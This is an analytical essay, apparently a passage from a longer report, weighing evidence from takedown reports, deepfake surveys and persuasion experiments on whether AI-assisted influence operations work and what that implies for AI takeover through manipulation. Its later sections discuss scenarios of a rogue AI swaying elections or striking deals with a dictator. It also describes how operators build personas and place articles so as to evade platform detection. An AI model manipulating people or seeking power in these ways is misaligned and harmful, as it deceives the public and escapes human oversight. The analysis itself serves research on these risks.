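Kapoor and Narayanan checked their forecast against the 2024 elections. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video fabricated by AI. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the cases by whether the makers intended to deceive, then estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor.

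They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. In the other 39 cases, making similar content without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. Four of those 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, so only 35 were attempts at political deception.

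The best-known example was a phone call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The call was a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, appeared seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the US election.

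Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the pattern to demand for false stories. These stories succeed mainly with people who already agree with their message, and who care little about production quality. Opponents will reject the stories however well made they are. They add that this explanation may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where parties of similar strength have already given voters all the partisan material they want.

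The survey is good evidence that AI gave the makers of these items little help. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because Kapoor and Narayanan estimated costs and did not measure anyone's beliefs. A database of known cases also misses any deepfake that nobody recognised. The cost of one forged video does not show what a million separate conversations would cost, and no campaign could hire people to hold that many for a few hundred dollars.

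*Generative Propaganda* (2025) suggests another reason why deceptive deepfakes are scarce. It found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone instead of attacking an opponent, to limit their legal and reputational risks. If that is right, deceptive deepfakes are scarce partly because creators chose not to make them, and their scarcity doesn't by itself show that they are ineffective.

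### What campaigns achieved before generative AI

Studies from before language models provide better evidence on persuasion itself, because the researchers compared people who received political messages with people who received fewer or none. The closest parallel to the operations in the takedown reports is the Russian campaign on Twitter during the 2016 US election, run by a company called the Internet Research Agency. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed about 1,500 Americans more than once during the election campaign and linked their answers to the posts in their Twitter feeds.

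Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian accounts. Exposure was highest among people who strongly identified as Republicans, and everyone saw far more posts from domestic politicians and news media. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

The demand-side account predicts this, since the content mostly reached people who were already inclined to agree with it. But because exposure wasn't randomly assigned, the study can't rule out small effects. It also covers only one platform and leaves out the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked that year.

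Field experiments avoid the first of these problems. A campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare them with voters it did not contact. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and estimated an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate. They then ran nine more, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold and also found an average effect of zero.

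The researchers found two exceptions. Campaigns had some effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Contacting voters long before election day also had an immediate effect, but it faded.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested whether the average hides some messages that work very well in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*. In 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, 34,000 people watched either one or more of 49 political advertisements or an unrelated one. The political advertisements moved opinions of the candidates by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for attack and promotional advertisements, in battleground and safe states, and among supporters and opponents.

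This experiment bears more directly on the inference than any takedown report does. The participants watched the videos, so a lack of reach can't explain the small effect. The effect was small even though the videos came from professional advertisers with large budgets.

More advertising does not seem to help much either. Simon and Altay cite an experiment by Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) on about two million persuadable American voters. Over eight months, people in the treatment group saw an average of 754 political advertisements on social media. The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout and produced only a small difference in turnout between Biden and Trump supporters. But the researchers measured only whether people voted, not whom they voted for.

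Nearly all of this evidence comes from American elections, where voters know the main candidates, have strong party loyalties and hear from both sides. One more advertisement therefore changes little. People may be easier to persuade on a subject they have never thought about.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* also objects that researchers who look only at averages can miss effects on the groups a campaign targets. A change too small to show up in a national average could still decide a close election. But such changes would be a poor way for an AI system to gain decisive power unless it could produce them repeatedly and in its own favour.

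### Persuasion that costs the listener something

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a prediction about much more capable AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), another Knight Institute essay. They expect AI to outperform people by as much as it does in chess on only a few real-world tasks. In some fields, they argue, trained humans already perform close to the limit of what is possible, because the rest of the outcome depends on chance. They name two such fields: forecasting political events and "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

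The condition about self-interest matters because participants in persuasion experiments often have little to lose by being persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor cite *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* as an example. In some of its tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to a model. In others, they could give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do without any manipulation. Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason to think that a model that passes such tests could talk an employee into doing something dangerous.

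Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the prediction in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and listed election manipulation among the widely predicted AI risks that had not materialised. They were replying partly to the writer Scott Alexander, who had objected that there was no reason to think evolution had made humans close to the best possible forecasters. They answered that they meant trained people with good tools, whose abilities improve as the tools do. Their reply focuses on forecasting, where the randomness of events sets the limit. It is less obvious what would limit persuasion in the same way. Listeners' stubbornness is a real obstacle, but nobody has shown that skilled humans already overcome it as well as possible.

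By 2026 critics were saying that events had disproved the prediction. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points to an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive in debates than humans were. It also mentions suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots. Neither quite settles the matter. People risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The suicides were as harmful as any outcome could be, but there is no comparison to show what effect a human in the chatbot's place would have had.

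*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, August 2026) reports a more direct test, in which participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly worse than the other. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of participants who chose the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points. Human advisers paid to persuade also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively. The chatbot lost none of its influence when participants were told that a bank provided it and had an interest in the outcome, which counts against the claim that wariness of sources protects people.

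The participants were making an unfamiliar choice and presumably did not realise that they were acting against their interests. Persuading someone to knowingly make a sacrifice is harder. But a manipulator would usually hide the harm, so the experiment is closer to the danger people worry about than a test of conscious self-sacrifice would be.

The human advisers in that study had an incentive to persuade but were not necessarily trained, so the study does not strictly contradict the prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) does count against the idea behind the prediction, which is that skilled humans are already close to the limit of persuasion. It reports that AI clearly beats experts in written conversation, apparently because it delivers so much information. If skilled humans were close to the limit, AI should not be able to clearly beat them at any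 kind of persuasion.

### From elections to takeover

Simon, Altay and Mercier write about elections and news, not about AI systems that seek power. Narayanan and Kapoor do link persuasion to the control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that keeping AI under control becomes much more tractable if it is not meaningfully more capable than people who have AI's help, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". They do not claim that failed influence operations have already shown the concern to be unfounded. More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but argued that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

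The full argument from failed operations to a lower risk of takeover is therefore a reconstruction. Its first premise, from Simon and colleagues, is that the main obstacles to mass persuasion lie in the audience, and that cheaper or better messages do not remove them. Its second is the takedown record, in which operators with ties to powerful states used capable models and still produced no visible shift in public opinion. An AI system that tried to gain power by swaying the public would face the same indifference and distrust. Anyone who expects it to succeed should explain which of these obstacles it would overcome, and how.

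*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI with superhuman persuasive ability that sways elections through social media. It dismisses present-day deepfakes as a poor guide because humans without such ability design them. A sceptic can fairly reply that this assumes what is in dispute. If a message fails because voters never see it or don't trust its source, a better message will not help unless the AI also solves those problems.

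The same work also describes a scenario in which a rogue AI offers a dictator technological or political advantages in exchange for help. Evidence about mass audiences is barely relevant to that case. The dictator would be listening and would have something to gain, so the AI would not need to persuade anyone to act against their apparent self-interest.

The reconstruction's point about powerful states is also weaker than it looks, because there is little evidence that those states used their best people. The reconstruction still gives a reason to ask for an explanation before accepting a story of takeover through public opinion. Line 4 of the disputed inference is the stronger claim that takeover by manipulation has become less likely.

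### Long and tailored contact

The main objection to this view is that it relies on evidence from brief contact with strangers. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, raised it in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. Barnes accepted that people should be hard to persuade in short interactions with parties they don't trust, but she thought the real constraint on persuasion was the supply of personal attention. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do. No campaign can provide every voter with a friend, but an AI company could come close. If people spent many hours with AI systems, those systems could greatly affect opinion even if they were no more persuasive than humans.

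In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier dismissed this possibility in a footnote as "entirely speculative". Two years later Simon and Altay addressed it directly. They doubted that deep attachments to chatbots would become common, and noted that users who do form them remain aware that the chatbot is artificial. Their best argument compares chatbots with romantic partners, who have more time and trust than any campaigner. People tend to choose partners who already share their politics, and there is only modest evidence that couples grow more alike afterwards. Where they do, shared circumstances such as income or children may explain it better than persuasion. If years of living together barely change a person's politics, Simon and Altay see little reason to expect a chatbot to do much better.

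The comparison is only partly convincing. Couples who agree from the start have little to persuade each other about. Most partners don't work steadily towards one political goal, whereas an AI system could do that for months without losing patience. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say their prediction may need some leeway because human patience is limited. Party loyalty is also among the hardest things to change, but an engineer may have no firm view when an AI system asks for wider access to a company's computers.

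The evidence from the 754 advertisements doesn't cover relationships either. It shows that repetition adds little when the viewer can't answer back, but not what happens when the persuader can find out why someone disagrees and respond. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change opinions significantly, but they stress that the evidence comes from people who were paid to take part and that traditional campaigning is still easier to scale. They also expect trust in AI to grow as the models become more accurate and more people use them, which would weaken one of the barriers their case depends on.

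Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has suggested that personal AI assistants could protect people even from a very persuasive AI. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the argument, everyone will have an assistant at least as smart as the attacker, and it will block manipulative messages much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. This could protect people from strangers, who already have trouble persuading them, but it would not help if the assistant itself were the manipulator.

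## The case that the operators were weak and lacked an audience

Low demand is one explanation for the operations' low reach. Another is that most of them never gave AI persuasion a fair test, because their operators were weak, lacked an audience, or both. Weak operators do the work badly, or do it for some purpose other than persuading anyone. Operators without an audience have no way to put their work in front of people, so even good work goes unread.

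If the operations failed because the operators were weak, a competent team with the same model should do much better, and a more capable model might supply some of the missing competence. If they failed because they lacked an audience, a competent team will also fail until it buys or builds an audience or reaches someone else's.

### Carelessness and quotas

Some of the operators' mistakes were easy to see. The Russian users who promoted the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. But the institute's website referred to Germany's "traffic-light coalition" as the "Svetofor coalition", which OpenAI traced to the word for traffic light in Russian and other Slavic languages. A Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

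But carelessness alone explains little, because some careless operations did well. In February 2026, OpenAI exposed No Bell, an operation by a user, probably in Russia, who wrote about African politics. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, somebody had removed the em dashes to hide the use of AI and left the text garbled. The supposed author of many of the articles, "Dr Manuel Godsin", had the same photo as a St Petersburg law student on a Russian networking site. OpenAI still placed No Bell in Category Four, because African news sites had published the articles.

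The operators' incentives explain more of the low reach. Trolling Stone, an operation in the same report, defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. Its users were in several countries, and the one in Pakistan had links to a business that ran such campaigns for hire. That user asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day and the team to report its progress daily. Most of the operation's comments appeared under articles it had produced itself. OpenAI concluded that the activity seemed designed more to look like engagement than to achieve any.

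Suppose a contractor earns $1 per post, and an employee can write 20 posts a day by hand or 200 with a language model. The model raises the day's income from $20 to $200, even if no real person reads them. Spending time on making posts interesting would only reduce their number. The contractor therefore has a strong reason to adopt AI and no reason to look for readers. OpenAI did not describe how Trolling Stone's client paid for the work, but a daily quota rewards much the same behaviour.

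Operators also used AI to impress their superiors. The people behind Sneer Review, a 2025 operation that was probably Chinese, had ChatGPT write internal performance reviews describing how well they were running the campaign, according to Neowin's *OpenAI exposes secret propaganda campaigns tied to multiple countries*. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the users behind the campaign against American data centres asked for help formatting links and usernames for worksheets. Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports on their own work, and sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that these "underlings" were using AI as a shortcut, as many office workers do.

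Operators who write their reports with ChatGPT are not the only ones who overstate their results. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, examined leaked files from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind the Doppelganger campaign. He argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the agency exaggerated its influence to the people paying it, and that alarmed Western coverage helped it do so. A contractor in that position can benefit from being exposed, regardless of what readers thought of its articles.

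Contractors supply posts because clients can count them. Clients would drop contractors who persuade nobody only if they could tell, and a provincial official or political party working from screenshots is no better placed to tell than OpenAI or Meta.

An operator with ample money and staff can still be weak at reaching an audience. The user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement described an organisation with at least hundreds of employees, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the organisation apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI found videos from the campaign on a YouTube channel, none with more than four views. The most popular cartoon it found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The user admitted in a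 status report that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts within days.

Early removal makes the operators' skill harder to judge, because a campaign that loses its accounts in the first week has little time to find readers, however good its writing is. In June 2025, Ben Nimmo said that companies had mostly disrupted the operations in OpenAI's latest report at an early stage, before they reached many real people (KPBS, 2025).

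### One prompt and six accounts

Josh Goldstein and Renée DiResta, who study online propaganda, stressed the importance of distribution in their 2024 commentary on OpenAI's first report. They argued that content matters only if people see it, believe it and share it.

Fish Food offers the best evidence on this point. Its users had ChatGPT generate material for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and for other accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. A user once asked for a batch of tweets in a single prompt and received seven. OpenAI found six on X, each on a different account. Their views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, on an account with over 600,000 followers.

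The number of views equals the number of followers multiplied by the views per follower, so the gap between the two tweets splits into two factors:

- The gap in views is 150,000 ÷ 57, or about 2,600 times.
- The gap in followers is 600,000 ÷ 827, or about 725 times.
- The larger account had 0.25 views per follower and the smaller one 0.069, a gap of about 3.6 times.

The gap of roughly 2,600 times is the product of a 725-fold difference in followers and a 3.6-fold difference from everything else, including the wording of the tweets, the time of day and X's recommendation system. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the difference in followers makes up about 84% of the gap, leaving 16% for the rest.

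This comparison is observational and covers only two tweets. OpenAI found only six of the seven posts, and comparing the best and worst of six will exaggerate the typical difference. The texts also differed, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. The operators may have given their best tweet to their biggest account, in which case wording explains some of the difference that seems to come from follower count. The effect of wording could also be larger than 3.6, because bad timing could have offset the benefit of a better text. A proper test would repeatedly assign the same texts to the same accounts at random. Still, wording alone is very unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold gap.

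A small following is partly a sign of low demand, as the demand-side view holds, but an operator can also pay for an audience. Rybar's subscribers chose to follow it, presumably because they liked what it posted, and A2Z's accounts may have had only around 20 followers each because hardly anyone wanted to read them. But Rybar's own price list, which a Fish Food user had ChatGPT translate, offered clients a network of amplifiers and paid publications in French-language media. Its most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year.

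The romance scam that OpenAI called Date Bait shows what can happen when operators do buy an audience. Its operators paid for advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and then to Telegram conversations that combined messages from human scammers with automated replies. A "mentor" who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressed the victims for ever larger payments. OpenAI thought the targeted advertisements were a key driver of engagement.

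Getting the victims to hand over money was harder than getting someone to like a post. The same methods would not necessarily work in politics, because a scam can profit from a few hundred lonely people who answer an advertisement, while a campaign to change a country's policy on Ukraine usually needs to persuade many more. People also did much of the persuading in the scams. But the case makes it hard to argue that AI-assisted messages are inherently weak, since the scammers used the same company's models as the propagandists.

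### Whether good posts would have spread anyway

The strength of the distribution argument depends on how far a very compelling post could spread from a tiny account. Suppose 20 people see a post, each viewer shares it with probability *s*, and each share reaches 100 new people. Each viewer then brings in an average of 100 × *s* more viewers.

If *s* is 0.5%, each viewer brings in half a viewer on average, and the expected total audience is 20 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 40 people. If *s* is 2%, each viewer brings in two more on average, and the audience can keep growing until the post runs out of interested people. Even then, most posts fail. The chance that none of the first 20 viewers shares the post is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. Other posts die out a little later, and only about 28% of all posts with this sharing rate take off.

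One good post from a small account can therefore easily fail, but out of a thousand such posts, about 280 should spread widely. The Rwandan network alone posted thousands of tweets, and OpenAI found none that spread widely. If real people saw those tweets, very few can have been as shareable as the posts in the example. Starting without an audience cannot explain all of those failures.

The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that 20 real people saw each post. Many of these accounts had mostly fake followers or none, and if only bots see a post, no real person can share it. A post that people do share, such as the 2024 hoax about a Russian troll, also doesn't necessarily change minds. An operator with a quota of 20 posts a day is unlikely to produce many shareable or persuasive posts, even with a model that could write better ones if asked.

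### Four operations that reached the news

By late 2026, four operations had worked around their lack of followers by getting their material into news outlets. They used AI in quite different ways.

| Operation | Route into the news | Main use of AI | Results on social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | Regional Argentinian sites published some articles | Translating and editing articles, writing comments | Typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions |
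| No Bell | African news sites published an invented academic | Writing articles and Facebook posts | One page had about 3,000 followers, and three had almost none |
| Dark Clark | Newspapers covered events that a hoax had caused | Internal reports, with some forged documents and audio scripts | Some fakes spread far enough to draw fact-checks |
| Bogus Bylines | Editors and a syndication service accepted articles | Revising articles, writing pitches and comments | Comments drew few views, likes or replies |

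In February 2026, OpenAI placed two operations, Trolling Stone and No Bell, at the low end of Category Four. Both had Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets and had few followers. Trolling Stone's pages had only a few hundred followers each, even though it filled them with short items of general Argentinian news. Its articles about Rudnev did better. One, which purported to refute a critical profile in *Rolling Stone Argentina*, appeared on several news sites under a Spanish-sounding byline a day after a Russian-speaking user edited it with ChatGPT. OpenAI could not establish how the operators had submitted the articles, so they may have paid to have some of them published.

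It is a little clearer how No Bell got its articles published. OpenAI found 53 articles online under Godsin's name, with a biography that claimed a doctorate from the University of Bergen and a post at an "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". A manager sent the ChatGPT user detailed feedback in Russian on some of the articles, which suggests more editorial care than a comment farm would take. The user generated the long articles with the same model as the Facebook posts, which stayed on pages that almost nobody read, but the articles got into established outlets.

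Dark Clark's greatest success began in May 2026, when, by the operators' own account, they emailed schools in Lima from an address that seemed to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom some Ukrainians admire and many Poles hold responsible for massacres. According to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, the operators reported that some schools obeyed and sent back photographs. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

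Dark Clark received its Category Five rating because of this chain of events, which depended little on persuasive writing. The schools complied because the order appeared to come from an authority they normally obeyed, and their compliance gave the newspapers a real event to report. A forger with a plausible email address could have done the same twenty years ago.

Dark Clark is also an exception to the pattern of failure on social media. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a TikTok video which falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine, and which a local fact-checker rebutted. During protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee warning that the government would soon cut off La Paz's supply. The government issued a denial. ChatGPT wrote scripts for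 some of the operation's fake recordings, so AI may have contributed to its success. But a frightening rumour about water can spread during a political crisis without being especially well written.

The operators' sham research centre, the Social Research Center, paid its staff under the name of an invented manager, Mia Clark. It published more than 60 articles and claimed to study the Indian diaspora and India's relations with Latin America. The deception was impressive, but the hoax that reached the European Parliament did not depend on the centre.

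### An institute with few readers

The International Burke Institute had most of what a front organisation needs, but it lacked readers. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, along with scholars who had died before the institute existed and a woman who did not know the site was using her name until Fortune (2026) contacted her. The operators tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites. UNICEF denied being a partner, but the institute's website continued to say that it was. The institute rejected the charge that it was not a legitimate think tank.

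Jessica Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, called the operation's reach modest and its infrastructure notable. Brandt, who used to direct the US government's centre on foreign malign influence, thought AI helped mainly with promotion. The operators could advertise the institute in several languages without the linguistic errors that had exposed earlier campaigns. Typical posts still got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels did better.

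The Iranian operators behind Bogus Bylines invented seven freelance journalists with thin biographies and a few social media profiles, which took far less work than inventing an institute. But they sent their articles to outlets that already had readers, while the Burke Institute published on its own website and waited for readers to come. A fake source that looks authoritative seems to achieve little until someone with an audience accepts it.

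The institute may not have had enough time. It registered its website in February 2025, but Fortune found from archived copies that it published nothing there until that October. OpenAI regarded it as an asset that the operators could have scaled up later. The front looked like a failure after ten months, but it might have been useful after five years, once journalists had begun to cite its index.

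### Persuading an editor is also persuasion

Distribution and persuasion are hard to separate in the Bogus Bylines operation. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to assess the draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions and, once the operators had approved them, wrote a covering email to the editor. It also wrote a professional biography for "Michael Harrison", one of the seven journalists. In this way the operators got almost 100 articles published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026, at a faster pace after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States.

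An editor who accepts an article has, in some sense, been persuaded. If AI can persuade editors, an operator's lack of followers is a weak explanation for failure, because the AI could have gained an audience by persuading a few people who already had one. On this argument, the many operations with no readers are evidence that AI is not very persuasive.

The operators behind most of the failed campaigns never asked ChatGPT to write to an editor, so they did not test its ability to persuade one. Bogus Bylines did succeed in some cases, but often with little persuasion. The *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly in Florida, received a column under the invented name "Ervin B. Hoskins" from PeaceVoice, a service that had supplied it with articles for years. The paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, found the column thoughtful and did not check who had written it, because he trusted the supplier. At the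 Daily Kos, an American progressive site, the operators posted in a community section where no editor reviews articles before publication.

Editors can also accept a piece without changing their minds about anything, as long as they think it suits their readers. As Mina points out, the arguments in these articles were not necessarily false, and an honest critic of American policy could have made some of them. The deception was about who was making them. Middle East Monitor, a British site that published at least 21 of the articles, might have accepted similar ones from a real freelancer.

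OpenAI's count of published articles doesn't show how persuasive the pitches were, because we don't know how many the operators sent. Getting 100 articles from 150 pitches would mean that ChatGPT was helping to write extremely successful pitches, while getting them from 5,000 would be a 2% success rate, which persistence explains better than persuasion does. Measuring how much ChatGPT helped would also require the success rate of similar operators who wrote their own pitches.

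Expert assessments of how much the AI mattered differ but are compatible. Linvill told NPR that it helped the Iranians write English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which such an operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. OpenAI, quoted by Antoniuk, said that both October operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before the age of AI, with some of the work made easier. ChatGPT may have helped Persian speakers write as well as a competent American freelancer, which is a real improvement for them but not evidence of unusual persuasiveness.

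Even so, the objection means the distribution argument has to change. By October 2026 one group had used AI to tailor articles to the requirements of people who controlled an audience. AI can help an operator reach someone else's readers, even though it cannot give a new account 600,000 followers. This will probably take less work as AI agents become able to research outlets and send pitches on their own.

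### A theory that could explain any failure

People who argue that AI persuasion is powerful can blame each failed campaign on lazy operators or a lack of followers, and attribute each successful one to skill or distribution. If they explain every result this way, their theory makes no prediction that a takedown report could contradict.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring distribution before looking at the results. An account's follower count, a campaign's advertising budget and a newspaper's readership can all be known in advance. The theory predicts that similar content will reach more people when it starts with a larger audience, and that improving the content will make much less difference. Fish Food fits the first prediction. No takedown report tests the second, because no company has compared good and bad writing from the same accounts.

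Nimmo argued in 2024 that operators would struggle unless they had a credible way to put content in front of people, and this forecast proved roughly correct. Two years later, the operations that used established outlets were the ones that reached Categories Four and Five. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI saw the same advantage across all the influence operations it had exposed.

Part of this agreement is built into the ratings, because an operation reaches Category Four by getting media coverage, so the ratings are not independent proof that getting into the media works. Audience figures would be better evidence, but they are mixed. Bogus Bylines got into at least one outlet with a very large following, but its articles often drew few comments or reactions, according to Johnson.

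The distribution theory would lose support if a series of AI-written posts spread widely from new accounts with no followers and no advertising, or if a set of campaigns with large, genuine audiences reached no more people than A2Z did. Neither has appeared in OpenAI's reports so far, which modestly supports the theory, given how many small accounts have tried to reach an audience.

The theory does not, however, cover what happens once people have read a message. Fish Food's most popular tweet had over 150,000 views, but nobody has measured whether it changed anyone's mind, and most of its audience probably already agreed with it. If low reach means that the operators did not test AI persuasion, it removes support for line 3 of the disputed inference, that AI persuasion is weak, without providing evidence that AI persuasion is strong. That question is left to studies of people who did pay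 attention.

The claim that the operators were weak implies that skilled operators would get more out of the same models. Testing this requires a skilled operation, and Dark Clark is the nearest thing to one in the record. Its operators could run a research centre, forge official correspondence and exploit an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians, yet they mostly used ChatGPT to write to their superiors. They may have found that its prose added little to a good hoax, or they may just as well have been slow to change methods that already worked. Bogus Bylines used a much simpler deception, relied on AI far more and reached Category Four.

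## The case that the reports miss the influence that matters

Audience indifference and weak operators would explain why influence operations failed, but the operations that matter most may not have failed. Companies can report only the campaigns they catch, and they rate those mainly by how far the content spreads in public. Public spread is a poor measure of an operation that works through private messages or threats.

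### Who gets caught

Careless operators are easier to catch than careful ones. Suppose operators run 100 campaigns. Eighty flood comment sections and fail, while 20 work quietly and succeed. If investigators catch half of the noisy campaigns and one in 20 of the quiet ones, they will find 40 failures and one success. The recorded success rate will be about 2%, although the true rate is 20%.

Nobody knows the real detection rates, and companies' choices about what to publish may bias the reports in the opposite direction. In its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. If companies leave out the dullest failures, the published cases will look more successful than all the cases they caught.

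In one of those cases, a French advertising agency called LKM Company used Claude to run about 70 fake news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic banned the account before the network had built a real audience, and rated the operation Category Two. Because the rating reflects only how far the operation had got by then, it doesn't show how far it would have gone without the ban.

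An AI developer also benefits if the public believes that misuse is serious enough to need strong safeguards and that its own safeguards worked. Reporting that it stopped a sophisticated operation early supports both beliefs. Outsiders can sometimes correct a company's account, as they did with the rating of Stop News, but they can't read the operators' requests to the model.

Evidence from outside the AI companies is therefore useful, and so far it also shows a lot of careless work. In *Cheap Tricks*, the social media analytics company Graphika studied nine ongoing operations and described their AI material as "slop". *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) used a language model to search 84 propaganda websites for fragments of prompts that operators had published by accident, and found some on 50 of them. One article still contained the model's note that it had included positive language about Putin.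 But this method also over-represents careless operators, because anyone who proofreads their articles leaves no such fragments.

### "Cyber special operations"

The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi is the clearest sign that operators can work without an AI company seeing what they do. The campaign apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused a user's request to help plan it. OpenAI learned of this only because the user came back later that month and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. OpenAI then found matching posts online, but they did not appear to come from its models.

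Another of the user's reports claimed that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see their requests or cut off their access. *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, an early report from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, predicted that propagandists would turn to open models if developers restricted access to the best ones. OpenAI could not confirm that the Chinese teams had used open models. But what it knew about the campaign came from one person's requests for help with their writing, which a more disciplined employee would not have made.

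The same reports suggest that working outside ChatGPT did not make the operation popular. In one, the user wrote that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of the posts, or less than 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. Since operators tend to overstate their results in such reports, the true share is unlikely to be much higher. So the low recorded reach is not just a result of which operators OpenAI can see.

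### The GoLaxy documents

Researchers learned about another Chinese operator, GoLaxy, from a leak, without relying on any AI developer. The Beijing company grew out of a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed 399 pages of its internal documents, which they later published as *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to a New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database, the company privately claimed that it could reshape public opinion for the Chinese government with a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, which aimed messages at individual internet users. According to Lawfare, the system collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas.

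In a 2025 essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune, Goldstein and Benson warned of slow, subtle manipulation that changes politics "without drawing attention", and concluded that a flood of falsehoods was no longer the main danger. If they are right, a low view count could be a sign that an operation is working as planned.

The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do than of what it achieved. The researchers said that the company had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, though Defense One (2025) noted that no one had publicly confirmed direct government control. Mareike Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, a study for the German Marshall Fund, reports that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be part of sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. Its industry developed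 by serving Chinese officials who want to control discussion at home, where censors can delete posts that paid commenters fail to drown out. Abroad, the companies generally can't rely on censorship.

Ohlberg also describes a trade-off that limits how large a hidden operation can become. To avoid detection, GoLaxy gave up bulk automation and made each persona behave like one person, posting from a single device with a stable internet address and keeping to one time zone. This makes the accounts harder to link to one another, but each new persona takes more work. AI can write the posts with little effort, but the operation still needs devices, addresses and accounts that survive the platforms' checks.

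### Personas built to last

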